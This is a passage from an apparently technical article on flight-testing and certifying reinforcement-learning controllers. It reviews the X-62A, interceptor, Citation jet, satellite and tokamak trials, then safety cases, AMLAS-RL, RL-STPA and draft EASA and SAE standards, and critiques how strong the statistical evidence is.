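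Agents from four teams first flew the real aircraft in December 2022, against simulated opponents. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more. The flights had no major problems but differed from the simulations in some ways that DARPA does not specify. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counts 12 flights in 16 days, including some by agents from a second programme. Engineers could switch agents in minutes, and could revise an agent and fly it again within hours.

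In 2023 the agents flew against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that they began with defensive manoeuvres and went on to nose-to-nose passes, as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights. Safety pilots on board could disengage the agent at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

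The aircraft also has an automatic safeguard from the late 1990s. It monitors more than 200 limits, according to the aviation news site The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said every test was low risk, meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

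### What the record shows about the agents

Gray's risk rating is based on the safeguards. It covered every agent, including those that had never flown, so it cannot have depended on any agent's reliability. The same safeguards made it possible to revise agents and fly them again within hours.

The 21 flights are weak evidence of the agents' reliability. The software changed by an average of almost 5,000 lines per flight, so the flights did not test one fixed controller. Even if one unchanged controller had flown all 21 without an accident, that would only show, with 95% confidence, that its accident rate was below about 13% per flight.

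The unused switch is better evidence, because it suggests that no agent alarmed its safety pilot enough during the dogfights to be stopped. But the automatic trips could have intervened first, and Kohler does not report how often they did. An assessor would want the number of trips per flight hour for each software version, and the limit that caused each trip, to help estimate how often the agent heads for danger. Without these data, the absence of accidents reflects only the combined performance of agent and safeguards, and is weak evidence of how safe an uncrewed aircraft would be, since it has no pilot to take over after a trip.

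A safeguard can also be flight-tested on its own. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on the X-62A in September 2024 of a run-time filter that blends a backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands near a limit. A human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the filter passed all 14 test points in five flights. Using a pilot in this way tests the filter near the limits, which a good learned policy might rarely approach.

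Singletary and colleagues count one test as a success although the measured force briefly went outside the permitted range of 0.2 to 4 g by a fraction of a g. This happened because the aircraft responds to commands with a delay. Fourteen successes would support a success rate of only about 81% even if the team had drawn the tests at random. A learned policy might also challenge the filter in ways a pilot would not, for example by reversing its commands many times a second.

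### Later flights with the same aircraft

In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin flight-tested agents that had to evade simulated missiles. In the project, called Have Remy, the best agents advanced through increasingly realistic simulators. According to the magazine Aerospace America, Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents, and at least five reached the final stage of about six flights. The crew took off, chose a scenario and an agent on a tablet, and took back control when the agent had evaded the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit.

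Most manoeuvres looked as expected, but one agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. The students were not prepared for this, although they had already watched agents fly in the most realistic simulator.

The military aviation site The Aviationist quotes Lockheed Martin's claim that over 100 test points showed "robust sim-to-real transfer". The participants judged the agents by whether their behaviour carried over from simulation to flight, and agreed that it did. They did not judge them by the number of missiles evaded, since some scenarios made escape impossible. Neither publication gives a numerical threshold for successful transfer, so a reader cannot tell what result would have counted as a failure.

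These agents still relied on simulated threats. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed the lack of real sensors and uncooperative opponents among the limits of the X-62A programme. The Air Force addressed some of these limits in April 2026 with a test called HAVE HEAT. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that an agent used live infrared data to intercept a real T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights. The article does not give the number of attempts, so the success rate cannot be calculated from it.

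A parallel test, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put an agent from an outside supplier on the aircraft and tried stricter rules for keeping agents within limits set by the operator. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the team completed all ground testing for both programmes within three months. Neither account of the 2026 tests explains how the agents learned, so the tests may not be evidence about reinforcement learning. They do show that the Air Force is using the aircraft to develop safeguards as well as agents.

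### A small aircraft that intercepts another

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes a trial with a much smaller aircraft and includes many of the details missing from the X-62A reports. A policy was trained with PPO to steer a model-sized aircraft towards another one. The policy receives filtered camera data and commands the throttle and control surfaces, with no conventional autopilot in between.

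The first flights were hard to interpret, because a failure could come from the policy or from the software that detects the target in the image. The team therefore inserted a virtual target into the camera data. This removed detection errors and left the real aircraft, wind and control surfaces in the test. Once the policy could reach a stationary virtual target, they tried a moving one and then a real aircraft whose pilot took evasive action.

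| Target | Attempts | Successes | 95% confidence interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual, stationary | 6 | 5 | 36% to over 99% |
| Virtual, moving | 8 | 4 | 16% to 84% |
| Real aircraft | 6 | 3 | 12% to 88% |

The intervals overlap too much to tell whether the real target was harder than the virtual ones. The standard of success also changed. With the moving virtual target, the aircraft had to come within 3 m, and an approach to 5.6 m counted as a miss. With the real target, pilots took over to prevent a collision. Distances estimated from video were 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 m for the three successful approaches, although the aircraft probably came closer in the last two. No exact distances exist because the target's flight log stopped after 17 seconds.

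Several failures had causes that the simulator did not include. In one attempt with the real target, the detector locked on to a bird or another aircraft, and the policy chased it. In two attempts with the moving virtual target, the aircraft steered away, probably because the filter's estimate of the target's position was far outside the training range.

Other problems came from the connection between the policy and the aircraft. The policy had trained with flight data arriving 40 to 50 times a second, but in early flights the aircraft supplied data only 10 to 20 times a second. At an airspeed of 25 m/s, the aircraft travels 0.5 m between updates when they arrive 50 times a second, but 2.5 m when they arrive 10 times a second, which is most of the 3 m allowed for a success. Van Hamersveld and colleagues describe matching the two rates as a key insight.

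Another input measured the time since the start of the attempt. It was always small in training, but on the aircraft the software ran continuously while the pilot switched its authority on and off. The input grew far beyond its range in training and made the policy unpredictable, so the team removed it.

After the flights, the team found an error in the simulator's equations that had made turning about twice as hard as in reality. The policy had flown successfully anyway, perhaps because training also varied the aircraft's properties by up to 30%, so a successful flight does not show that the simulator is right. The policy performed slightly worse in the corrected simulator than in the faulty one. It also constantly swings the rudder back and forth, in simulation and in flight. The team tested several explanations for this but confirmed none.

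### A flight controller that learns in the air

The policies described so far learned before take-off. *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) describes trials of a controller that learns in flight, using a Cessna Citation II business jet. The controller starts each trial with no knowledge of the aircraft. For the first 20 to 25 seconds, it moves the control surfaces in a set pattern and estimates how the aircraft responds. It then learns to follow commanded pitch or roll rates, using the estimated model to predict the future penalty for errors. The long-term aim is a controller that can adapt after damage or a fault.

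The controller retains nothing between trials, so each trial is a separate training run on a real aircraft. Konatala and colleagues list all 21 trials, including five that failed, which makes the record unusually complete. The earlier "sequential" method fixed the controller's parameters after a learning phase, while the later "continuous" method kept updating them.

| Learning method | Successful pitch trials | Successful roll trials |
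|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 5 of 7 | 0 of 3 |
| Continuous | 3 of 3 | 8 of 8 |

In two of the failures, the controller learned a model with inverted parameters, and in one of these its commands were also inverted. In another failure, the learning phase was too short. The move to continuous learning may not explain the whole improvement, because the team had also used the earlier trials to refine the test signals and the length of each phase.

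Even if the trials were independent and alike, the 11 consecutive successes would show only that the success rate is at least about 76%, at 95% confidence. The success criterion was also broad. The table of results marks the first trial as meeting the specification despite its oscillating response, yet describes the third as the "first success".

The conditions were much easier than an emergency. The controller handled one axis at a time and followed commands from a computer instead of a pilot. To test adaptation, the pilots lowered the landing gear or extended the flaps, then steadied the aircraft before switching the controller on to learn again. It coped with all three changes, though its response oscillated slightly with the flaps fully extended. The trials did not test whether it can recover when the aircraft changes suddenly mid-manoeuvre, and a damaged aircraft may not have 20 seconds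 for learning.

In *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) call these flights the first of their kind in this class of aircraft. The flights give an assessor evidence about the learning procedure rather than a particular policy, because no frozen policy is carried over to the next flight.

### Testing a spacecraft controller in stages

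Satellite operators get few chances to test a controller in orbit, so Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) add real components to their tests one stage at a time in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*. They applied the method to a learned policy that points a small satellite's sensor in a required direction but turns it away when it points too close to the Sun.

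| Stage | What is real | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Nothing | Thousands |
| Processor in the loop | The spacecraft's type of processor, running the policy | 10 |
| Hardware in the loop | Processor, attitude control board and reaction wheels | 8 |
| Orbit | The whole satellite | Flight test |

They also used a more detailed simulation between the first two stages. In every stage, the policy's actions affect what it observes next. Traditional spacecraft tests often play back recorded data instead, so they can show that the software runs but not what its decisions lead to.

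The processor stage exposed two faults. The policy sent new pointing commands before the satellite had settled after the previous ones, and the software had an error in how it calculated those commands. The team fixed both on the ground.

Ten tests can be enough to find faults like these, which affect almost every run. If a fault appears in only 10% of runs, ten tests miss it 35% of the time. The few hardware tests complement the thousands of simulated ones, which are better at finding rare failures but cannot find faults in hardware that the simulation omits.

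The satellite's attitude in orbit usually differed from the simulation by less than 5°, with the largest differences just after big turns. The sensor stayed at least 45° from the Sun, as required. To maintain that angle, the policy did not meet its other requirement, to point within 30° of the target, about 1,250 seconds into the test. A separate program that monitors the policy's internal signals had predicted worse performance from about 900 seconds. That would leave almost six minutes to react, but one correct warning does not show how often the program misses a problem or raises a false alarm.

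The agreement is encouraging, but the satellite was a favourable case. No wind acts on it, and its policy only chose directions for a conventional attitude controller to follow. The interceptor's policy commanded the control surfaces itself, so errors in the aircraft model affected it more directly.

### Fusion plasma and cooling systems

Operators have more time to step in at some industrial plants than at others. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy that was trained in simulation and then used on TCV, a research fusion device in Switzerland. The policy adjusted 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second to hold the hot plasma in various shapes. This system also depended on a handover, because a conventional controller started each plasma before the policy took over.

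No operator can correct individual commands at that speed. A plasma in TCV lasts at most a few seconds, so even a hundred successful experiments would total only a few minutes of operation. Losing control there usually ruins only one experiment, whereas in a large power plant it could damage the reactor wall. The results show that the method can work on a real plasma, but not that it is reliable enough for a power plant.

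Cooling systems respond far more slowly than aircraft. A building warms up over minutes or hours, which usually gives staff time to return to the old controls. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% in tests of learned control at two commercial facilities. But energy savings measure performance, not safety. For a hospital or data centre, an assessor would also need to know how often temperatures or equipment went outside their limits, and how often the conventional controls took over.

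### Which policies get to fly

Teams usually fly only their most promising policies and seldom publish results for the rest. Van Hamersveld and colleagues trained more than 120 policies but report only the one that succeeded in flight. They are open about this, and they aimed to show that such a policy can work, but their results cannot show how often the training procedure produces a policy that flies well.

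We can partly correct for the selection, because the team stopped developing new policies once this one had reached the stationary virtual target. Its five successes in six attempts helped the team choose it, so they may overstate its reliability. The later attempts, with the moving virtual target and the real aircraft, came after the choice, and 7 of 14 succeeded. Those tasks were harder, so selection does not explain the whole drop, but the 14 attempts are less biased evidence about the policy.

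Have Remy similarly narrowed dozens of agents to at least five. Choosing the agents that score best in simulation makes sense for safety and cost, but it can favour agents that exploit errors in the simulator. A team could check for this by also flying a few agents with average simulated scores, if the safeguards allow it. If the agents rank differently in flight than in simulation, the simulator is a poor guide for choosing between them.

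The tr ​ials also took place under selected conditions. A person aimed the interceptor at its target before switching the policy on, and pilots trimmed the Citation for steady flight before each trial. These precautions are reasonable in a first test, but they mean that the results apply to a narrower operating domain than the eventual use, in which the controller may have to start from a bad position.

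### Where flights and simulations disagree

In flight, a policy often behaves much as it did in simulation. The interceptor used nearly full throttle and swung its rudder as it had in simulation, and the satellite turned away from the Sun as predicted. Success rates are harder to compare. In simulation, the interceptor did best when it chased a target from behind and much worse when it approached at an angle. In flight, it succeeded in one sideways and one nearly head-on approach to the moving virtual target. These successes appear to conflict with the simulations, but eight attempts are too few to tell.

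The clearest conflicts involve things that the simulator left out or got wrong, such as the data rate, the running timer and the bird. A team can look for some of these before take-off by running the actual flight software against the simulator, as Hobbs and colleagues did. It will notice others, such as the bird, only if someone thinks of them or they happen.

Engineers can also learn more from each flight than whether it succeeded. Hobbs and colleagues reran their simulations from the satellite's actual starting conditions and compared the simulated and measured motion over time. Each flight then provides thousands of measurements for checking the simulator, although it is still only one test of the policy. The check would be stricter if engineers set the permitted difference before the flight. Comparing the interceptor's measured and simulated turns might have exposed the error in the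 equations that was not apparent from the number of successful interceptions.

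## Safety cases and certification rules for learned controllers

A team at the flight-test stage may have results from repeated training, millions of simulated landings, a proof about its monitor and a few dozen real flights. Some of these results are about the training procedure, while others are about a frozen policy or a model of the plant. A safety case connects them to the assessor's decision.

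### How a safety case is built

A safety case starts with a claim precise enough that it could be shown false. An argument breaks this claim into smaller ones and explains why together they establish it. Evidence supports each smaller claim, and stated assumptions specify when that evidence is valid. Engineers often draw the safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims, arguments and evidence.

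For the landing drone, the top claim might be that a named version of the policy, used with a named version of the monitor, has an accident in fewer than one in 100,000 landings in winds up to 10 m/s. The argument could be that an accident happens only if the policy steers the drone toward danger and the monitor and its backup also fail. The table shows part of such a safety case, with invented numbers.

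| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The policy heads for danger in fewer than 1 landing in 1,000 | 3,000 simulated landings, none of which headed for danger | The simulated gusts and deck motion match the real ones |
| The monitor and backup fail in fewer than 1 in 100 of those cases | 300 simulated rescues, all successful | The rescues start from situations the policy really gets into |
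| The drone carries the software that the team tested | A checksum of the parameters and code | Nobody changes either one after the tests |
| The drone lands only in winds up to 10 m/s | A wind measurement before each approach | The wind does not rise during the approach |

Writing the case down exposes its weak points. The first two rows use the same simulator, so if its gusts are too mild, both claims may fail together. Each claim has 95% confidence, so the confidence that both are true could be as low as 90%. For the second row, if the policy heads for danger once in 1,000 landings, the team needs about 300,000 simulated landings to collect 300 realistic rescues, unless it searches for dangerous situations directly.

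### AMLAS-RL, stage by stage

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS-RL, a procedure for collecting this kind of evidence during development. It adapts AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), an earlier method for supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known correct answers. At the end of each of six stages, the team fills in a template argument with the evidence from that stage.

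The example is a simulated wheeled delivery vehicle. It has to reach a destination before its energy runs out, spend little time in eight unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle.

In the first stage, the team describes the system and its operating domain and sets safety requirements. A hazard study found that about 20 time steps in unsafe zones could put the goods at substantial risk, so the vehicle could spend no more than 20 steps there. It also had to reach its destination in at least 60% of missions and could hit the obstacle in at most 10%. An aircraft would face far stricter limits.

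The second stage translates the requirements into terms that the engineers can train for. In supervised learning, this might mean a limit on how often a detector misses an object. A controller's individual actions are harder to classify as safe or unsafe, so Imrie and colleagues recommend judging whole sequences of actions. In their example, the learned policy controlled the entire vehicle, so the requirements carried over unchanged. The team also told the engineers which requirements conflict with reaching the goal, since a shortcut through an unsafe zone may save time.

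AMLAS-RL differs most from AMLAS in the third stage. AMLAS requires training data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. A reinforcement learning agent has no fixed dataset, so AMLAS-RL applies these four properties to the simulator and the training plan. The simulator must reproduce the real dynamics, cover the operating domain and supply inputs like those of the deployed system. Training must explore widely enough. The developers write plans for training and for their own tests. An independent team writes a verification plan, which the developers are not allowed to see.

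The vehicle exists only in simulation, so Imrie and colleagues could assume that the simulator represented it perfectly. Their example therefore does not show how to justify a simulator of a real machine. They plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot.

In the fourth stage, the developers write the reward function, train one or more candidate policies and use their own tests to choose the best. They record their design choices, including the reward, in a log. The vehicle earned reward for progress towards its destination, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. However, the published formula subtracts penalties that are already negative, so programming it literally would reward collisions.

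In the fifth stage, the independent team tested the chosen policy on 500 random missions and 250 that began close to the obstacle. It also ran 5,000 missions to build a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle, which it analysed with a model checker.

| | Required | Developers' tests | Random missions | Starts near the obstacle | Model checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
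| Average steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 per mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle missed two of its three requirements when it started near the obstacle, and Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage. They describe the sixth stage, integration into the whole system, only as a plan. The team would log the sequence of events before each failure and look for behaviour that the reward does not penalise. For instance, the vehicle might have learned to drive everywhere in reverse, which could damage the goods.

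### What the vehicle's results support

The requirement limits each mission to 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the team reported an average over missions. If half the missions spent no time in the zones and the other half spent 32 steps there, the average would be 16, even though half the missions broke the limit. The team should have counted the missions that exceeded the limit.

The success rates are also too close to the 60% limit to show whether the policy meets the requirement. With 1,000 trials, a measured rate of 60.2% is compatible with a true rate between about 57% and 63%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 60%, the developers would need about 160,000 trials with the same result. The 57.6% measured near the obstacle has an even wider margin of error, so the policy's "pass" and "fail" on this requirement could reflect the same underlying rate.

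About a third of the random missions ended with neither an arrival nor a collision, which means the vehicle ran out of energy. In the developers' tests, successful missions used only about 89 of the 250 units of energy on average, so the vehicle may have got stuck rather than travelled too slowly. A team that knew why the energy ran out could fix the fault, but the 60% figure alone would give them no reason to investigate.

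Two further errors show why an assessor needs to be able to recheck the results. The reported collision rate of 7.56% is impossible in 1,000 trials, because it would mean 75.6 collisions. In the definition of the model's states, code 2 means a collision and code 3 means arrival, but the formulas for the model checker swap them. Taken literally, the first formula requires the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. The reported results look sensible, so these errors are probably in the text and not in the software, but a model checker would not have flagged the wrong formula.

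AMLAS-RL, as published, does not require training with several seeds or a hyperparameter sensitivity analysis. This omission is defensible for the policy under test, because the fifth stage tests that policy directly. The hidden verification plan also protects against the winner's curse, at least the first time it is used.

The gap matters when a policy fails and the team has to repeat the loop, as it did here. If the next policy reaches the destination in 65% of missions, the cause may be the revised training plan or a luckier seed. The fourth-stage log would be a natural place to record the seeds, the settings search and every rejected candidate. The verifiers would also need new tests for each attempt, because the developers know by then that they test starting positions near the obstacle.

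### Finding the hazards

The requirements in a safety case are only as good as the hazard analysis behind them. A common method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed. It treats accidents as failures of control, not only as chains of component failures. Analysts draw the system's control structure and ask how each command could be unsafe. A command to climb, for example, could be missing, too weak, too late or given in the wrong situation.

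This is difficult for a learned policy, because a single network produces all the commands and nobody can isolate the part that produces the climb command. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces part of the analysis with experiments. The method trains one policy for the whole mission but tests it separately in each phase. Engineers can divide the mission into phases by time, by expert judgement, or by grouping states in which the network's internal activity is similar.

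Senczyszyn and colleagues use the example of a simulated quadrotor that delivers a package in a forest. It has to stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles, fly no faster than 15 m/s and deliver within 0.5 m of its target. The losses to prevent range from a person's death to a failed mission. The hazards that could lead to these losses are flying too close to an obstacle, not reaching the target and not recovering from an excessive manoeuvre. They tuned PPO over 50 trials, trained the policy for 20 million steps and divided the mission into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing.

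Next, the engineers disturb each phase systematically. The proposed ranges include:

- sensor noise, a delay of up to five frames and the loss of up to half the field of view;
- noisy motors that respond up to five time steps late;
- wind of up to 40 mph, fog and moving obstacles.

Disturbances that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in combination, so the method searches a grid of combinations. Seven adjustable quantities with five values each give 78,125 combinations per phase. At 100 flights per combination, three phases would need about 23 million flights. Senczyszyn and colleagues propose importance sampling to concentrate the tests where failures are likely.

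The ranges need checking. A 40 mph wind is about 18 m/s, faster than the drone may fly. If that speed limit applies relative to the air, no policy could hold the drone's position in such a wind, and a failure there would be due to the aircraft's limits, not a fault in the learning.

Engineers can use the results to narrow the operating domain, for example by forbidding flights above a certain wind speed. They can also change the training, with stronger simulated wind, a larger penalty for hard touchdowns or a curriculum in which the wind gradually increases. After retraining, they repeat the analysis on the new policy. Narrowing the domain is less ambitious, but it leaves the policy and most of the evidence about it unchanged.

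Testing each phase separately carries the same risk as testing joined policies separately. In the obstacle test, the drone starts at a fixed distance from the obstacle, but in a real mission it arrives at whatever speed and angle the earlier flight produced. The test's starting states should therefore come from complete missions. For a multi-policy system, the analysts would also have to treat each handover between policies as a command that could come too early, too late or not at all.

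### What a better result in wind proves

In a hypothetical round of this loop, a learned drone controller keeps the required separation from obstacles in 100% of baseline runs in calm air but only 55% of runs in heavy wind. The engineers add wind to the training, and the retrained policy keeps the required separation in 95% of the windy runs.

The drop from 100% to 55% is strong evidence of brittleness, which the baseline tests alone would not have revealed. The improvement to 95% suggests that the original training lacked experience of wind and that the drone is physically able to cope with it. The engineers therefore have a reason to retrain the drone before they restrict where it may fly.

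A 95% rate is still poor for safety because it means a violation in one windy flight in 20. It also comes from a new policy, which may behave differently in calm air, fog or with a delayed sensor, so the earlier baseline result no longer applies. Because training now includes wind, a fair test needs gust patterns that were absent from training. Part of the difference may also come from the random seed, unless the engineers repeated both kinds of training with different seeds.

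Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no formal guarantee and still needs people to interpret the results. The method's main contribution to a safety case is that it traces each test to a specific loss, the hazard that leads to it, and the phase and disturbance in which it could occur.

### What European aviation rules cover

A safety case for an aircraft also has to satisfy the aviation authority. Regulators grade equipment by the harm its failure could cause. The Air Current describes five development assurance levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Levels closer to A require more rigorous development.

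In Europe, the work that matters most for learned controllers comes from the regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and from two industry organisations, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States. The two organisations are jointly writing a technical standard (ED-324 at EUROCAE, ARP6983 at SAE). None of the relevant EASA or industry documents is final.

| Document | Learning methods | Status |
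|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Supervised and unsupervised | Proposal; comments closed in March 2026, responses pending in September |
| EASA's concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning | Draft guidance; comments closed in August 2026 |
| ARP6983/ED-324, first version | Supervised only, frozen | Draft; publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
| Reinforcement learning supplement to ED-324 | Reinforcement learning | Draft; publication planned for 30 June 2027 |

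NPA 2025-07 is a notice of proposed amendment, in which EASA publishes draft rules for comment. EASA (2026) dates it to 10 November 2025 and describes it as a response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that EASA will extend the framework to reinforcement learning later. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026) reports that a second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

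The landing drone would fall outside this proposal, both because it was trained by reinforcement learning and because it acts without a person. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, which EASA calls Levels 1 and 2. Level 3, "advanced automation", includes operations in which there may be nobody present to intervene.

Proposed Issue 03 addresses both gaps by adding reinforcement learning and Level 3 applications to the agency's technical guidance, according to EASA (2026). It is still a consultation draft, and a concept paper is not binding even when complete. The June blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) quotes the draft's statement that it "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance".

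According to the blog, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system. Instead, the applicant describes precisely the conditions the system must handle, and this description serves as a "proxy" for tracing each behaviour to a requirement. Requiring this description is sensible, but it is a weak substitute on its own because a system can still fail within the described conditions. The Go program KataGo lost to its adversaries in legal positions on an ordinary board, which any domain its developers declared would have included.

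The blog also describes "shadow operations", in which a system runs in service to gather real-world data. This would provide only limited evidence about a policy whose commands have no effect. Another controller would fly the drone and determine its approach and its camera's view of the deck, so the policy's errors would never lead to the situations they would cause if it were in control.

### Repeatability and the simulator

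EASA's earlier guidance indicates how its demands might apply to reinforcement learning. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, summarises the objectives of EASA's first two concept papers, which concentrate on supervised learning. Their central idea is *learning assurance*, which means showing that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected" and that the model performs well on new data.

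Applicants must be able to trace how they produced each version of a model, from the raw data through the training runs. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the raw data itself by acting in a simulator. A complete trace would therefore have to include the simulator version, the seed, the settings and the reward, and perhaps the type of GPU, because small rounding differences between GPU types can change the final policy.

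The guidance also distinguishes the training environment from the trained model that runs on the aircraft. Applicants who want credit for claiming that their training process reliably produces a safe model should qualify the training tools, which means showing that the tools are trustworthy. EASA prefers applicants to rely on the training environment as little as possible and to concentrate on the frozen model.

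This preference is hard to follow with reinforcement learning. A supervised network that recognises runways can be tested on an independent set of real photographs, but a landing policy must be tested in an environment that responds to its actions. In practice, most of the tests usually run in the same simulator that was used for training. A second, independently written simulator would reduce this dependence, as would checking the first one against flight measurements.

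The trained model also has to behave the same way after engineers convert it for the aircraft's computer. The policy in van Hamersveld and colleagues' interceptor became unpredictable when a timer on the aircraft ran far beyond its training values.

### The industry standard

The first version of the ARP6983/ED-324 standard will cover only supervised models that stop learning before use, at level C or lower, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides for an August 2025 meeting with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Reinforcement learning would follow in a second version. Engineers cannot use the first version for equipment that a hazard assessment puts above level C. A landing controller whose failure could kill someone on deck might well be above that limit.

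At that time, the committee was dealing with about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's page for the European half of the committee, *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The supplement on reinforcement learning, due in mid-2027, is a "gap analysis" that will identify where the standard falls short for such systems. It may not tell engineers how to fill those gaps.

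### Whether existing principles are enough

Some engineers and regulators think the established principles of aviation safety are enough if everyone applies them strictly. On this view, a frozen policy is software with requirements, an operating domain, a version number and test results. If it meets its requirements with enough margin, how it got its parameters is secondary.

The FAA leans this way. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it wants to keep AI within existing processes and develop new methods only where the old ones are clearly inadequate. It works through individual applications. Its main example is a small neural network by Collins Aerospace that recommends cruise altitudes to pilots. The company and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance, without any new regulation. (Cofer, one of the paper's authors, works for Collins.)

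The case shows that the existing process can accommodate a neural network, but the example was deliberately easy. The function is at level D, the second lowest, and a pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The network also replaces a conventional algorithm, so its answers can be checked against that algorithm's. A landing policy can't be checked this way, because nobody knows the correct thrust for every combination of gust and deck motion.

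A frozen model on suitable hardware can give the same output every time for the same input, as The Air Current notes. This weakens a common objection to treating networks as ordinary software, which is that they are non-deterministic. EUROCAE's committee page, for example, describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". A policy trained with PPO normally chooses its actions at random from a learned distribution, but engineers can have it always take the average action instead. Its behaviour is then repeatable, although it may still be hard to predict for untested inputs.

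The better objection concerns traceability. If a requirement states that the drone must climb away when the deck tilts by more than 10°, an engineer can find the line of conventional software that compares the tilt with 10° and check what happens next. In a network, thousands of parameters contribute to the decision, and none of them corresponds to the requirement.

This also makes structural coverage uninformative. In this standard check, testers record which parts of a program their tests have run, and a branch that never ran indicates a missing test or an unintended function. In a conventional program, the coverage report would show if no test had triggered the climb. In a neural network, every input passes through all the neurons, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. The report would show full coverage even if the policy could not climb away.

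EASA asks for additional evidence about data and learning, and wrote in its September 2026 summary that requirements alone may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) likewise describes the current software standards as insufficient. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos argue that existing regulation offers no adequate way to show compliance for reinforcement learning, and they propose certification requirements specific to it.

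The same gap appears in road vehicles. Imrie and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis by Salay and colleagues that proposed changing ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, to accommodate machine learning. The standard grades hazards partly by whether the driver could still prevent harm. A learned controller in a driverless car would get no credit for a driver's ability to intervene, much as the X-62A's safety record would mean less without its safety pilots.

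*What Is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) argues, according to Imrie and colleagues, that traditional assurance relies too heavily on deterministic behaviour to suit adaptive systems. Its proposed safety argument includes continuous monitoring, safe reconfiguration and a transition to a safe state when something goes wrong, and it would change as the system does. This suits a controller that keeps learning, such as the one tested on the Citation jet. For a frozen policy, most of the safety case can stay fixed, but monitoring in service is still valuable because conditions may change.

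The two positions are closer than they seem. Hazard analysis, precise requirements, independent verification and version control all apply to a learned policy without much change. Reading and tracing the code no longer provides adequate evidence, so behavioural tests have to provide more of it. Since tests alone cannot show that a policy meets the most demanding failure rates, the old principles, strictly applied, imply that a learned policy should not be the only safeguard against a catastrophe.

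Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's initial position is to accept no machine-learning components at level A or B, and not to lower a component's level merely because it is part of a larger system. A team therefore cannot assume that adding a monitor will lower its policy's level. According to the blog post, Issue 03 proposes a reduction of one level for systems shown to make operations safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failures.

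For now, a team with a learned landing controller would have to negotiate the required evidence case by case, through the FAA's process for individual projects or EASA's special conditions. The team would probably have the best chance of approval for a use where a failure would destroy only the drone, with no people near the deck. The FAA's roadmap favours gaining experience first in lower-risk settings, including uncrewed aircraft and cargo flights.

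## A validation programme worked through for one controller

Suppose a team wants approval for a drone that lands on a ship using two learned policies. The approach policy flies the drone to a point 5 m above the ship's deck, where the landing policy takes over. A run-time monitor can abort the descent. The drone must crash in fewer than 1 in 10,000 landings in winds up to 10 m/s.

The illustrative programme below combines methods published by researchers and regulators. No authority has accepted it as a standard, and another team could reasonably choose different numbers.

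The team first defines a crash as any touchdown above a set speed or tilt, any contact with something other than the pad, or any flight that runs out of battery. Every attempt counts as a landing. An aborted attempt is not a crash, but the controller also fails if it aborts more than 5% of attempts, because otherwise it could pass by never touching down.

### Separate data for tuning, selection and testing

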